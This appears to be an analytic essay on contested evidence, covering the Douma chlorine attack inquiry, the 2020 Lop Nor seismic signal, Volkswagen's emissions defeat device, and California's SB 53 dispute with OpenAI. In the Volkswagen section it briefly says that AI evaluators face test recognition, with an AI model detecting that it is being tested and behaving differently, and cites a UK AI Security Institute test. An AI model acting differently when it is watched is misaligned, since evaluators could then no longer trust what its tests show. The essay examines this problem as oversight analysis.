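The dissent on toxicology came mainly from Brendan Whelan, an inspector who helped to draft the interim report. In June 2018 members of the mission consulted German military toxicologists. *'Highly Protected'*, an article by Mate in The Grayzone, a news site that supports the dissenting inspectors, reports that these experts ruled out chlorine because the victims appeared to have collapsed almost at once, in piles in the middle of two rooms, without trying to escape. Quoted excerpts from the minutes of the meeting record another objection, that the foam at the victims' mouths came from fluid in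 the lungs, which the experts said chlorine would not produce in the three or four hours before the bodies were filmed.

The identification team replied that how quickly the gas acts depends on its concentration. At 25 to 50 parts per million, fluid builds up in the lungs over three to four hours, so the objection holds for moderate exposure. Above 400 parts per million, people die within minutes. The team estimated the concentration in the building at 1,000 parts per million or more. In its computer models, gas from the rooftop cylinder cut off escape from the third floor in about 20 seconds and from the second floor in about a minute.

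Many residents had been sheltering in the basement. Local advice was to go upstairs during a gas attack because chlorine sinks, but the cylinder was on the roof, so going upstairs took them towards the source. UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* quotes the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, saying that the basement and the upper floors "were lethal places to stay".

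This account explains the failure to escape better than the Germans allowed in their objection. But the models assume that the cylinder emptied into the building, so they can't confirm that it did. The team also considered whether the bodies had been brought from elsewhere. It saw no wounds on them, and their stiffness in the early hours of 8 April suggested that they had died no more than 9 to 16 hours earlier. This rules out older corpses, but not those of people who had died elsewhere earlier the same day.

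The toxicology section of the 2023 report does not mention the German consultation, so readers cannot tell whether those experts would have changed their minds if they had known the estimated concentration.

### The 2023 conclusion

The team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders between 7.10 and 7.40 pm, killing 43 people it could name. Flight observers had recorded at least five helicopters of the right type over Douma in that half hour. The team called manual placement "highly unlikely" but gave no probabilities. It could not determine whether one helicopter or two had made the drops, or who gave the order. Two sources said Syrian officers had discussed using chlorine that evening, but the team did not rely on them because it could not corroborate their account.

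The identification team therefore reached a stronger conclusion than the 2019 mission about whether the gas came from the cylinders. The mission had called this "possible", while the team found "reasonable grounds" to believe it. The chemical evidence and the frost justify the stronger conclusion. The similarity to cylinders from two earlier attacks adds less support, because the same team had attributed those attacks to Syria under the same standard. The lack of any evidence of staging gives some support, since Syria and Russia controlled the site from mid-April and had strong reason to produce such evidence.

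The member states, not the team, had the authority to make a final finding of non-compliance. Syria's foreign ministry "totally" rejected the report, according to Press TV's *Syria strongly rejects OPCW 'misleading report' on alleged 2018 chemical attack* (2023).

### The leak inquiry and the tribunal

The OPCW had responded to the leaked assessment with an inquiry into confidentiality, led by its own deputy director-general, Odette Melono, with outside investigators. *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) refers to Henderson and Whelan as Inspectors A and B. It describes Henderson as a minor helper who was never formally a member of the mission. He had ignored an instruction not to contact outsiders and had given classified files to university professors. Whelan had never left the command post in Damascus. He agreed in writing to the published interim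 report, then left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis was done. Both men refused to cooperate, and the investigators could not establish who had leaked the document.

These findings affect how much weight each man's opinion deserves. Henderson, for example, had not seen the work of three outside experts the mission consulted in late 2018. But the findings have no bearing on whether a cylinder with a clean nose could have broken a concrete roof. The inquiry did not examine that question, and the remedies it announced all concerned confidentiality.

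In 2026 a tribunal of the International Labour Organisation, which hears staff disputes at international bodies, ruled that the OPCW had denied Whelan due process. It awarded him 20,000 euros in damages. Al-Bab (2026) reports that people who deny the attack took the ruling as vindication. Almassian, who supports Whelan in *Whistleblower Vindicated*, acknowledges that the tribunal did not rule on the wider dispute over the evidence. In a pleading in the case, quoted by Mate, the OPCW did admit that information from the toxicologists "was not included in the Final Report".

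### Evidence since December 2024

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities have cooperated with the OPCW. In January 2026, the OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita in 2016, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026). The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

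By late November, Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages on its old chemical weapons programme and opened sites that inspectors previously could not enter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). In May, inspectors had found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons. That discovery makes Assad's denials less credible in general, but it is weak evidence about the two industrial cylinders in Douma. Flight logs or loading records from Dumayr, the airbase where the identification team thinks the helicopters took off, would be much more useful, but none of these reports mentions any.

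Such records may matter in court. In *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, Abdulghany (2026) argues that Syrian prosecutors should charge someone only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence. A finding of "reasonable grounds" against an air force would not be enough to convict one of its officers.

### Recording disagreement within an inspection team

The OPCW left the German toxicologists' view out of its 2019 report, so when it leaked, it looked like a truth the OPCW had suppressed. There may have been good reasons to discount the view, since the toxicologists gave it before most of the analysis was done. The OPCW could have explained in one paragraph whom the mission consulted, what they thought and why the mission disagreed. Syria and Russia would have quoted that paragraph, but they used the leaks anyway, and by then the OPCW appeared to have something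 to hide.

Leaks can also make a dissent look bigger than it was. A former inspector told the 2020 UN briefing that by July 2018 the team had "serious misgivings" about whether an attack had occurred. The OPCW maintains that everyone who drafted that month's interim report agreed to it. Outsiders cannot determine how many team members had doubts, because no public record exists of what each member thought at the time.

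An inspection body could attach a short statement from each dissenter to its report. The statement would need to specify which conclusion the person disputes, what evidence they saw and what part they played in the investigation. Henderson's statement would have shown that he helped measure the scene, had not seen the outside experts' work, and disputed how the cylinders arrived, which is a separate question from whether there was chlorine. Inspectors may fear reprisals from their own governments, so the body could publish their roles but withhold their names. The body would also need to limit the statements' length and require them to be relevant, or a member state could use a friendly inspector to fill the report with objections.

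The body should then answer each objection in the same document. The 2023 report does this well for Henderson. It quotes his reasoning, identifies the unexplained 500-metre assumption and explains what would follow without it. But it came almost four years after his assessment leaked, and by then many people had decided whom to believe.

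## The 2020 seismic signal at China's Lop Nor test site

The public case that China carried out a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020 consists almost entirely of one faint recording from a seismic station in Kazakhstan. The Douma inspectors had more evidence to argue over, including cylinders, samples and witnesses.

### The accusation and the recording

In Geneva on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, describes this as the first direct American charge that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. In 2019 the State Department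 had said only that China "probably carried out" tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons in 2018.

*US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (Landay, 2026) reports the seismic details that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave on 17 February. Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had measured a magnitude 2.75 explosion about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nor (also spelled Lop Nur), China's nuclear test site in Xinjiang. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and said that the data did not fit an earthquake or mining blasts.

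The station belongs to a worldwide monitoring network run by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. On the day Yeaw spoke, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 GMT on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said the network could identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, and he said the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

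Eleven days earlier, Floyd had said that the network detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) finds the change between his statements unexplained. The two statements are compatible, because an event too small to classify does not have the characteristics of a nuclear test. CTBTO analysts may also have found the two events only once they had an exact time to check. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that the organisation's reviewed bulletin listed only one event in the region that day, a larger one more than an hour later. Still, the first statement was too reassuring, because the network can miss explosions below 500 tonnes, and the lack of a detection is therefore little evidence against a 10-tonne one.

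China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, treats China's failure to offer a convincing alternative explanation as evidence against it. That failure deserves little weight, because a government that had tested nothing might not know what caused such a small tremor. A refusal to release recordings from Chinese seismic stations closer to the site would be stronger evidence.

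### Telling explosions from earthquakes

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and produces mainly P waves, which are compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other and produce strong S waves, which shake the rock at right angles to their direction of travel. Seismologists divide the size of the P waves by the size of the S waves, and a high ratio at high frequencies suggests an explosion. One team used this ratio to distinguish all six declared North Korean nuclear tests from natural earthquakes in the region, according to the Seismological Society of America.

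The method can be extremely reliable when the signals are clear. Kitov and Rozhkov (2017), in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, compared North Korean tests with the small tremors that followed them and found the two groups at least 20 standard deviations apart. Their comparison used known explosions and combined measurements from three stations. Even so, they warned against extending the result to ordinary earthquakes in the same area.

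NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found that the 2020 signal had strong P waves relative to its S waves, as an explosion would produce. But it said it could neither confirm nor refute the American allegation. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the signal was weak and recorded at a single station, so a natural event was still possible.

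The number of stations matters because an earthquake sends out stronger waves in some directions than in others. In some directions the P waves are strong and the S waves weak, so a station there may record a P/S ratio like that of an explosion. Data from stations in other directions would distinguish the earthquake from an explosion.

Noise makes a weak recording even harder to interpret. Suppose the true amplitudes are 4 units for the P waves and 2 for the S waves, a ratio of 2. If noise can shift each measurement by up to 1 unit either way, the station could record any ratio from 3/3 = 1 to 5/1 = 5.

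A single station also gives only a rough location. Analysts estimate the distance from the delay between the P and S waves, and the direction from the order in which a wave crosses the station's sensors. At 720 kilometres, an error of five degrees in direction shifts the estimated location by about 63 kilometres. The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi places both more than 100 kilometres from the test site. NORSAR said that nobody could determine the location precisely.

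SWP nevertheless places the source beneath the test site and interprets the second event as the collapse of an underground chamber after the explosion. A collapse would have to happen in the same place as the explosion. The coordinates do not support a shared location, but they are too rough to rule it out. The second event at North Korea's 2017 test may also have been a collapse, but it came about eight and a half minutes later.

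Natural earthquakes occur near Lop Nor. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves of a magnitude 4.8 earthquake resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests. The earthquake's waves were roughly 100 times larger than those of the 2020 event. Experts have reached opposite conclusions about very small events. In 2015 one group of researchers identified a magnitude 1.5 event in North Korea as a small nuclear explosion, and a year later seismologists at Columbia University concluded from its wave ratios that it was probably an earthquake.

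Kitov searched the monitoring network's recordings of 21 to 23 June 2020 for signals similar to those of known events. His program found 30 candidate events in a large area around Lop Nor, but no analyst had reviewed them. Two thirds fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which he takes as a sign of mining and other industry. He had taken only the date of the alleged test from the news, and he does not say whether the 09:18 events were among the candidates. If most of the candidates are real, small tremors occur daily in the region.

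The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how American analysts came to focus on 22 June. If they searched years of recordings for the tremor that looked most like an explosion, they would have found a suspicious one even if China had conducted no tests in that period. A seismologist writing for the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) guessed that AI was one reason the event had resurfaced. If other intelligence had already pointed to that date, the signal would be much stronger evidence. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had such intelligence.

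### The effect of a large cavity

US officials say China hid the size of the explosion by "decoupling" it. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and cracks it, sending out strong seismic waves. If the bomb hangs in the middle of a large cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, and its pressure may be low enough for the walls to flex and spring back. Much less of the energy then becomes seismic waves. The United States and the Soviet Union each tested the method during the Cold War.

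According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated that the signal matched an explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes without decoupling. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* puts Yeaw's figure at 10 tons for a nuclear explosion or 5 for a conventional one, both within that range. Analysts calculate the true yield of a decoupled explosion by multiplying the apparent yield by the decoupling factor. Liang takes the factors for salt and hard rock from a 2012 report by the US National Academies, and Kitov gives the one for tunnels.

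| Where the explosion took place | Decoupling factor | True yield if the apparent yield is 3 tonnes | True yield if the apparent yield is 15 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in rock | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Long cavity similar to a tunnel (chemical explosions) | 5 to 10 | 15 to 30 | 75 to 150 |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 60 to 120 | 300 to 600 |
| Salt dome, the best result on record | 70 | 210 | 1,050 |

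China's known underground tests at Lop Nor were in granite and other rock, so the salt figures probably do not apply. The remaining range, 3 to 600 tonnes, runs from a modest chemical blast to a test useful for designing new warheads.

SWP multiplies Yeaw's figure of 10 tons by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons, then argues that a yield this large strongly suggests a nuclear explosion because lawful chemical experiments are smaller. This reasoning is circular, because the yield is large only if the explosion was decoupled, and the main reason to think it was decoupled is the suspicion that it was an illegal nuclear test. Without decoupling, the signal fits about 5 tons of ordinary explosive. SWP acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive.

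A cavity big enough to hide a nuclear test is hard to build. Kitov estimates that a test of about one kiloton would need a cavity with a radius of roughly 20 metres, which means removing some 33,500 cubic metres of rock. If the volume rises in proportion to the yield, a 300-tonne test would need about 10,000 cubic metres. He adds that gas can escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. Nobody has announced finding radioactive traces from June 2020. Satellite photographs show new construction at Lop Nor, including at least one tunnel, but the American and Russian test sites have expanded too. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez found no conclusive evidence for or against the American claim.

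Proof of an explosion would not by itself prove a violation, because the treaty allows chemical explosions and plutonium experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States has conducted 34 such experiments in Nevada since 1992. Analysts cannot distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one using seismic waves alone.

### A worked example with illustrative numbers

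Bayes' rule, which multiplies an observer's prior odds by the strength of the evidence, shows how little one recording of this kind can settle. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that the signal came from either a nuclear test or a natural earthquake. A single weak recording shows a ratio this high for 80 per cent of nuclear tests and 20 per cent of earthquakes. The likelihood ratio is therefore

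0.80 / 0.20 = 4

A sceptic knows that small earthquakes are common in Xinjiang and gives a nuclear test a prior probability of 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49. An accuser has read the 2019 compliance report, seen photographs of the new tunnel and perhaps knows of secret intelligence, and starts at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1. The recording multiplies both odds by four, to 4 to 49 for the sceptic and 4 to 1 for the accuser. The table also shows how the odds would change if more stations had recorded the event and each gave independent evidence of the same strength.

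| Number of stations | Combined likelihood ratio | Sceptic's probability of a nuclear test | Accuser's probability of a nuclear test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 7.5% | 80% |
| 2 | 16 | 25% | 94% |
| 3 | 64 | 57% | 98% |
| 4 | 256 | 84% | 99.6% |

The observers agree on how strong the evidence from one station is, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. The sceptic would need data from four stations to become as confident as the accuser is after one.

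The same arithmetic can be reversed to find Yeaw's prior odds. If his "very little possibility" of another cause means 5 per cent, his posterior odds are 19 to 1. With a likelihood ratio of 4, his prior odds were 4.75 to 1, a probability of about 83 per cent. On these numbers, most of his confidence came from something other than the signal. He may have had good reasons for it, but he has not made them public.

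The example so far leaves out chemical explosions, which produce the same high ratio as nuclear ones. Suppose that half of the innocent explanations are chemical explosions and half are earthquakes. An innocent event then produces this ratio with a probability of

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.80/0.50 = 1.6, which raises the sceptic's probability to only about 3 per cent and the accuser's to 62 per cent. More stations would now help much less, because even if they ruled out an earthquake completely, the ratio would be only 0.80/0.40 = 2 and the sceptic's probability would still be below 4 per cent. Yeaw's argument that the signal did not come from mining does not remove this limit, because a lawful chemical experiment could also be a single explosion.

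The sceptic could still reasonably ask China to explain the signal.

### Why inspectors cannot visit

Under the test-ban treaty, a government can ask another to clarify a suspicious event, directly or through the CTBTO. It can also request an on-site inspection, in which an international team looks for evidence around the suspected source. The member states, not the CTBTO's staff, make the final judgment on what an event was.

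None of these procedures is available, because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not. China, the United States, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, itself one of the nine, therefore cannot request the inspection that might support its accusation. SWP argues that signatories must still avoid undermining the treaty's purpose, but that obligation does not give any country the right to inspect.

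An inspection would also have had trouble finding the right place. The treaty's protocol limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres across, so a single area could not include both of the CTBTO's sets of coordinates. By 2026 the short-lived radioactive gases would have decayed, although a large cavity would probably still leave traces.

Another of the treaty's measures is voluntary reporting of chemical explosions, but it covers only those of 300 tonnes or more, so a 10-tonne blast would not qualify.

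Governments can arrange visits without a treaty in force, as the Americans and Soviets did for their joint experiment in 1988. SWP reports that the Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to the Nevada test site, and that China and Russia declined.

### The Nevada experiment of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in P Tunnel at the Nevada site. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that the purpose was to improve detection of decoupled explosions like the one the United States accuses China of conducting. The experiment also used radiotracers, which are radioactive substances that instruments can track. The Energy Department said the data would help validate scientific models and refine detection algorithms.

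If engineers know how much explosive they used, they can use seismic recordings to measure how much a cavity in that rock weakens the signal, which would narrow the range of possible yields. The recordings could also show whether this weakening, called decoupling, changes the ratio of P to S waves. If decoupled explosions produce a lower ratio than the one NORSAR measured, the American account would become less likely. The tracers could show how readily gas escapes, and so how much the absence of radioactive traces counts in China's favour.

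Applying these results to Lop Nor would be risky, because American analysts had already misjudged Soviet yields in Kazakhstan by using a formula fitted to Nevada. The experiment also cannot be used to estimate how often natural earthquakes near Lop Nor produce ratios like the one in the 2020 recording. Seismologists could estimate that by measuring the ratio for many small earthquakes and mine blasts that the same station has already recorded from the area. Their estimate would replace the invented 20 per cent in the worked example.

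The best way to calibrate the signal would be to set off a chemical explosion of known size at Lop Nor and record it at the station in Kazakhstan, but only China could allow this.

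## Volkswagen's diesel emissions tests

Unlike the 2020 event at Lop Nor, tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars could be repeated by anyone who obtained a car. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested two Volkswagens and a BMW, obtained from two rental agencies and a private owner. Both Volkswagens passed the official laboratory test, but on the road they emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that help form ozone near the ground. Volkswagen did not dispute the measurements, but for more than a year it offered an innocent explanation for them.

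### The laboratory driving cycle

Before selling a new car in the United States, a manufacturer must obtain a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by showing that the car meets the emissions standards. The main test takes place on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. The driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds called FTP-75, which covers 17.8 kilometres in about 31 minutes and never exceeds 91 kilometres an hour. Two shorter laboratory cycles cover aggressive driving and the use of air conditioning. For the cars in this dispute, the limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

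A fixed schedule makes results repeatable. In three runs of one Volkswagen, California's laboratory measured an average of 0.016 grams per kilometre, with a standard deviation of 0.002. But it also lets every manufacturer know in advance exactly how the car will be driven. The EPA ran its own confirmatory tests on some new cars, and the rules also required tests of cars that had covered at least 50,000 miles, but these tests all used a dynamometer too. American rules required on-road checks of heavy trucks but not of passenger cars.

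The emissions limit applied to the laboratory cycles, so high emissions on the road did not by themselves break it. The law did, however, ban "defeat devices". *Hearing on "Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations"* (2015), a House Committee on Energy and Commerce staff memo, defines these as features that make the emission controls less effective in normal driving conditions. Exceptions include features that protect the engine from damage or help it start. A manufacturer had to list every feature that adjusted the controls according to speed, temperature or anything else the car could sense, and explain why each was not a defeat device. The EPA therefore depended on the manufacturer to disclose these features.

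### The West Virginia road study

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned the study from West Virginia University. European researchers had already found that diesel cars on the road emitted on average 4 to 7 times what their standards allowed, and the ICCT wanted to know how cars certified to the stricter American limits performed.

Thompson and colleagues called the cars Vehicles A, B and C. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* identifies them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The Jetta had a trap that stored nitrogen oxides and periodically cleaned itself, while the other two injected a urea solution into the exhaust to break the gases down. The researchers fixed a flow meter to the exhaust pipe and ran a heated tube from it to a gas analyser inside the car. A separate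 petrol generator powered the instruments so that they would not add to the engine's load. The researchers drove five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road.

| | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides on the road, as a multiple of the limit | 15 to 35 | 5 to 20 | 1 or less, but about 10 on the mountain route |
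| Nitrogen oxides on FTP-75 in California's laboratory, as a multiple of the limit | 0.5 | 0.4 | not tested there |

The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory, and the Passat about 14 to 54 times as much.

Ordinary differences between a road and a laboratory explain little of this. With two people and the equipment on board, the Volkswagens weighed 9 to 11 per cent more than the weight used in certification. The Jetta also emitted up to 90 per cent more while burning soot out of its particle filter. Even if emissions rise in proportion to weight, these two effects together only about double them. The researchers started the road tests with a warm engine, which should have lowered the road results, because FTP-75 includes a cold start, when emissions are usually higher. One of the Los Angeles routes followed nearly the same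 streets that engineers had used to develop the federal cycle.

The BMW's results show that a diesel car could meet the limit on most of these roads. The comparison with the other two cars is imperfect because the BMW was driven through central Los Angeles on a public holiday, when light traffic raised the average speed from 24 to 38 kilometres an hour. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested.

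The researchers also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its nitrogen oxide emissions averaged six times the limit, but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. The emission controls evidently worked outside a laboratory at least some of the time.

### Volkswagen's explanation and recall

The EPA and California's Air Resources Board (CARB), which sets the state's own emissions standards, began investigating in May 2014. Volkswagen attributed the high emissions to "various technical issues and unexpected in-use conditions". This was believable at first because urea systems work poorly when the exhaust is cool, as it often is in slow traffic, and the European results suggested that diesels commonly emitted more on the road than in the laboratory.

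Michael Horn, who ran Volkswagen's American business, later testified to Congress that he had heard in the spring of 2014 of a possible breach of the standards "that could be remedied", and had learned that regulators could test for defeat devices (Horn, 2015). The hearing transcript, *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2016), records him saying that engineers in Germany had confirmed the university's results and were developing software fixes. The two sides therefore disagreed about the cause of results they both accepted.

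On 2 December 2014 Volkswagen gave the regulators its own test results and proposed to recalibrate the engines. It began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars that month. CARB started testing the fix on 6 May 2015, in the laboratory and on the road, and found only a limited improvement. It gave Volkswagen and the EPA the results on 8 July, and several technical meetings followed.

Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that questioned Horn, asked whether the recall had been a ruse to buy time. Horn said that, as far as he understood, nobody in the American company had known of a defeat device when the recall began. Whatever its purpose, the recall gave regulators a way to test Volkswagen's explanation. If the engines had only needed recalibrating, emissions on the road should have fallen close to the limit.

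### How the software recognised the test

The cars' engine software had two sets of instructions. One ran the emission controls fully during an official test, and the other weakened them in normal driving. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American, the software distinguished the two situations by the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

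Each of these readings helps reveal a laboratory test because the test differs so much from real driving. A car on a dynamometer's rollers has no corners to turn, so its steering wheel hardly moves, and its speed follows a published schedule almost exactly. A car that has covered several kilometres of stop-and-start city driving without turning the wheel is almost certainly on a dynamometer. The software needed no special sensor because modern cars already take these readings.

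This is test recognition, in which a product detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Evaluators of AI models face a version of this problem, which arose in the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5.

Repeating the FTP-75 test or measuring emissions more precisely during it could not have settled the dispute, because both explanations predicted that the cars would pass. The likelihood ratio would have stayed at about 1 however many times they passed.

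| Test | Expected result if the cause was technical | Expected result if software recognised the test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard laboratory cycle | Pass | Pass |
| Road driving | High emissions in difficult conditions | High emissions in most conditions |
| Road driving after the recall | Emissions close to the limit | Emissions still high |
| Altered laboratory cycle in mild conditions | Pass | High emissions, if the software no longer recognises the test |

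The road study alone only moderately favoured test-detecting software over a technical fault as the explanation. The failed recall was better evidence, although a company can also misdiagnose a real fault. An altered laboratory cycle can distinguish the two explanations more clearly. An engineer can keep the temperature, load and average speed of the standard test but change the order of the speeds or turn the steering wheel. Such changes should not affect emissions if the cause is a technical fault, but they might if software is looking for the standard test.

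### Withholding the 2016 certificates

By the summer of 2015, the regulators had strong reasons to suspect Volkswagen, but they did not know what was in its software. To act against cars already on the road, they would have had to show that Volkswagen had broken the law. Volkswagen knew how the software worked and could keep suggesting technical causes that would each take months to check.

Volkswagen needed certificates to sell new models. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce memo, the EPA and CARB told the company in August that they would not certify its 2016 diesels until it explained the high emissions and assured them that the new cars would not have them. DeGette dated the refusal a month earlier. Until then, the unresolved argument had suited Volkswagen because it could keep selling cars. The refusal moved the burden of proof to the company. Iraq had been in a similar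 position over the Al Samoud 2, and some proposals for regulating AI would also make approval depend on the developer's evidence.

Regulators needed weaker evidence to refuse a certificate than to punish Volkswagen, but a mistaken refusal could still have done a lot of damage to an innocent company. DeGette said that diesels made up almost 25 per cent of sales at one Volkswagen dealership she visited in Denver, and its staff had no part in designing the engines. The EPA and CARB had more than a vague suspicion, because they had a large measured gap, a failed remedy and a specific question that only Volkswagen could answer.

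Volkswagen admitted to both agencies on 3 September 2015 that it had installed what was effectively a defeat device. The admission came within weeks of the refusal and ended almost sixteen months of argument. DeGette said the company was "essentially forced to come clean". The timing supports her, but the refusal came soon after CARB's retests, which had left Volkswagen without a credible technical explanation. The refusal or the retests alone might have taken much longer to produce an admission.

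### The violation notices and penalties

On 18 September the EPA issued a formal notice of violation covering about 480,000 cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years, all with 2.0-litre engines. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts their emissions at up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen said that about 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software. Its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned on 23 September.

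In January 2016 CARB rejected Volkswagen's new plan to repair the cars. CARB's chair, Mary Nichols, said in the board's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan* that the company had cheated and then "tried to cover it up".

The maximum civil penalty for selling a car without a valid certificate was $37,500, or $18 billion for 480,000 cars. According to EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen agreed in June 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the claims over the 2.0-litre cars. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges and pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

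### Unannounced and on-road tests

The EPA changed its testing a week after the violation notice. In *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, a letter to manufacturers, Bunker (2015) warned that the agency might test any car under driving cycles and conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to encounter. He did not specify the cycles, which made it much harder to write software to recognise them. CARB also told manufacturers that it would begin enhanced testing of modern diesel cars.

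On 2 November, CARB's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations* reported that recent tests had found evidence of more defeat devices, in larger Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche models with 3.0-litre engines. According to the Congressional Research Service, the EPA alleged that these cars emitted up to nine times the standard.

Testing with portable instruments also became part of the oversight of Volkswagen, and EPA's *Other Documents and Reports* includes the company's reports on these tests for 2017 and 2018. European officials had begun work on road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) compiled data from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. Most of the European data came from participants in a European Commission working group that was already adding real driving to the approval process for new cars.

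A car's software has more difficulty recognising a road test than a laboratory test, but road results are harder to compare with a legal limit because traffic, hills, weather and driving style vary from trip to trip. Fiat Chrysler raised this objection when the same West Virginia centre tested two of its diesels, apparently for a law firm that was suing the company. In a statement published by Automotive Testing Technology International, Fiat Chrysler questioned which road results were comparable with the EPA's laboratory procedures and complained that the centre would not discuss its report.

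A company accused on the basis of road data has an obvious interest in raising this objection, but it is sound when a car exceeds the limit by a small amount. The Passat's long trip averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre with a standard deviation of 0.21, so its emissions varied widely from one stretch to another. A regulator who uses road tests has to allow for such variation, either by setting a higher limit for the road or by averaging many trips. The Jetta, at 15 times the limit or more, would have failed under any sensible allowance, but a car that cheated and emitted twice the limit might pass.

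## OpenAI's safety evaluations and California law

California's law on advanced AI requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules. It sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, unlike the emissions limit that Volkswagen and every other car maker had to meet. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, of breaking its own rules, and the dispute has since extended to later models. In November the state sued OpenAI, mainly over how it tested its models and what it told the public about those tests.

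### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed a different AI safety bill the year before, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). SB 53 took effect in January 2026. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, explains that the law's main requirements apply to developers with revenue of at least $500 million.

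These companies must publish a safety framework describing how they will prevent catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that they must follow the framework and must not make misleading statements about their compliance. They must also publish transparency reports about their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The act protects employees who report risks and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Metaverse Law.

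If releasing a model counts as one violation of SB 53, the fine cannot exceed $1 million, however many people use the model. That is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company in this group. Volkswagen's maximum penalty, by contrast, grew with every car it sold and reached $18 billion.

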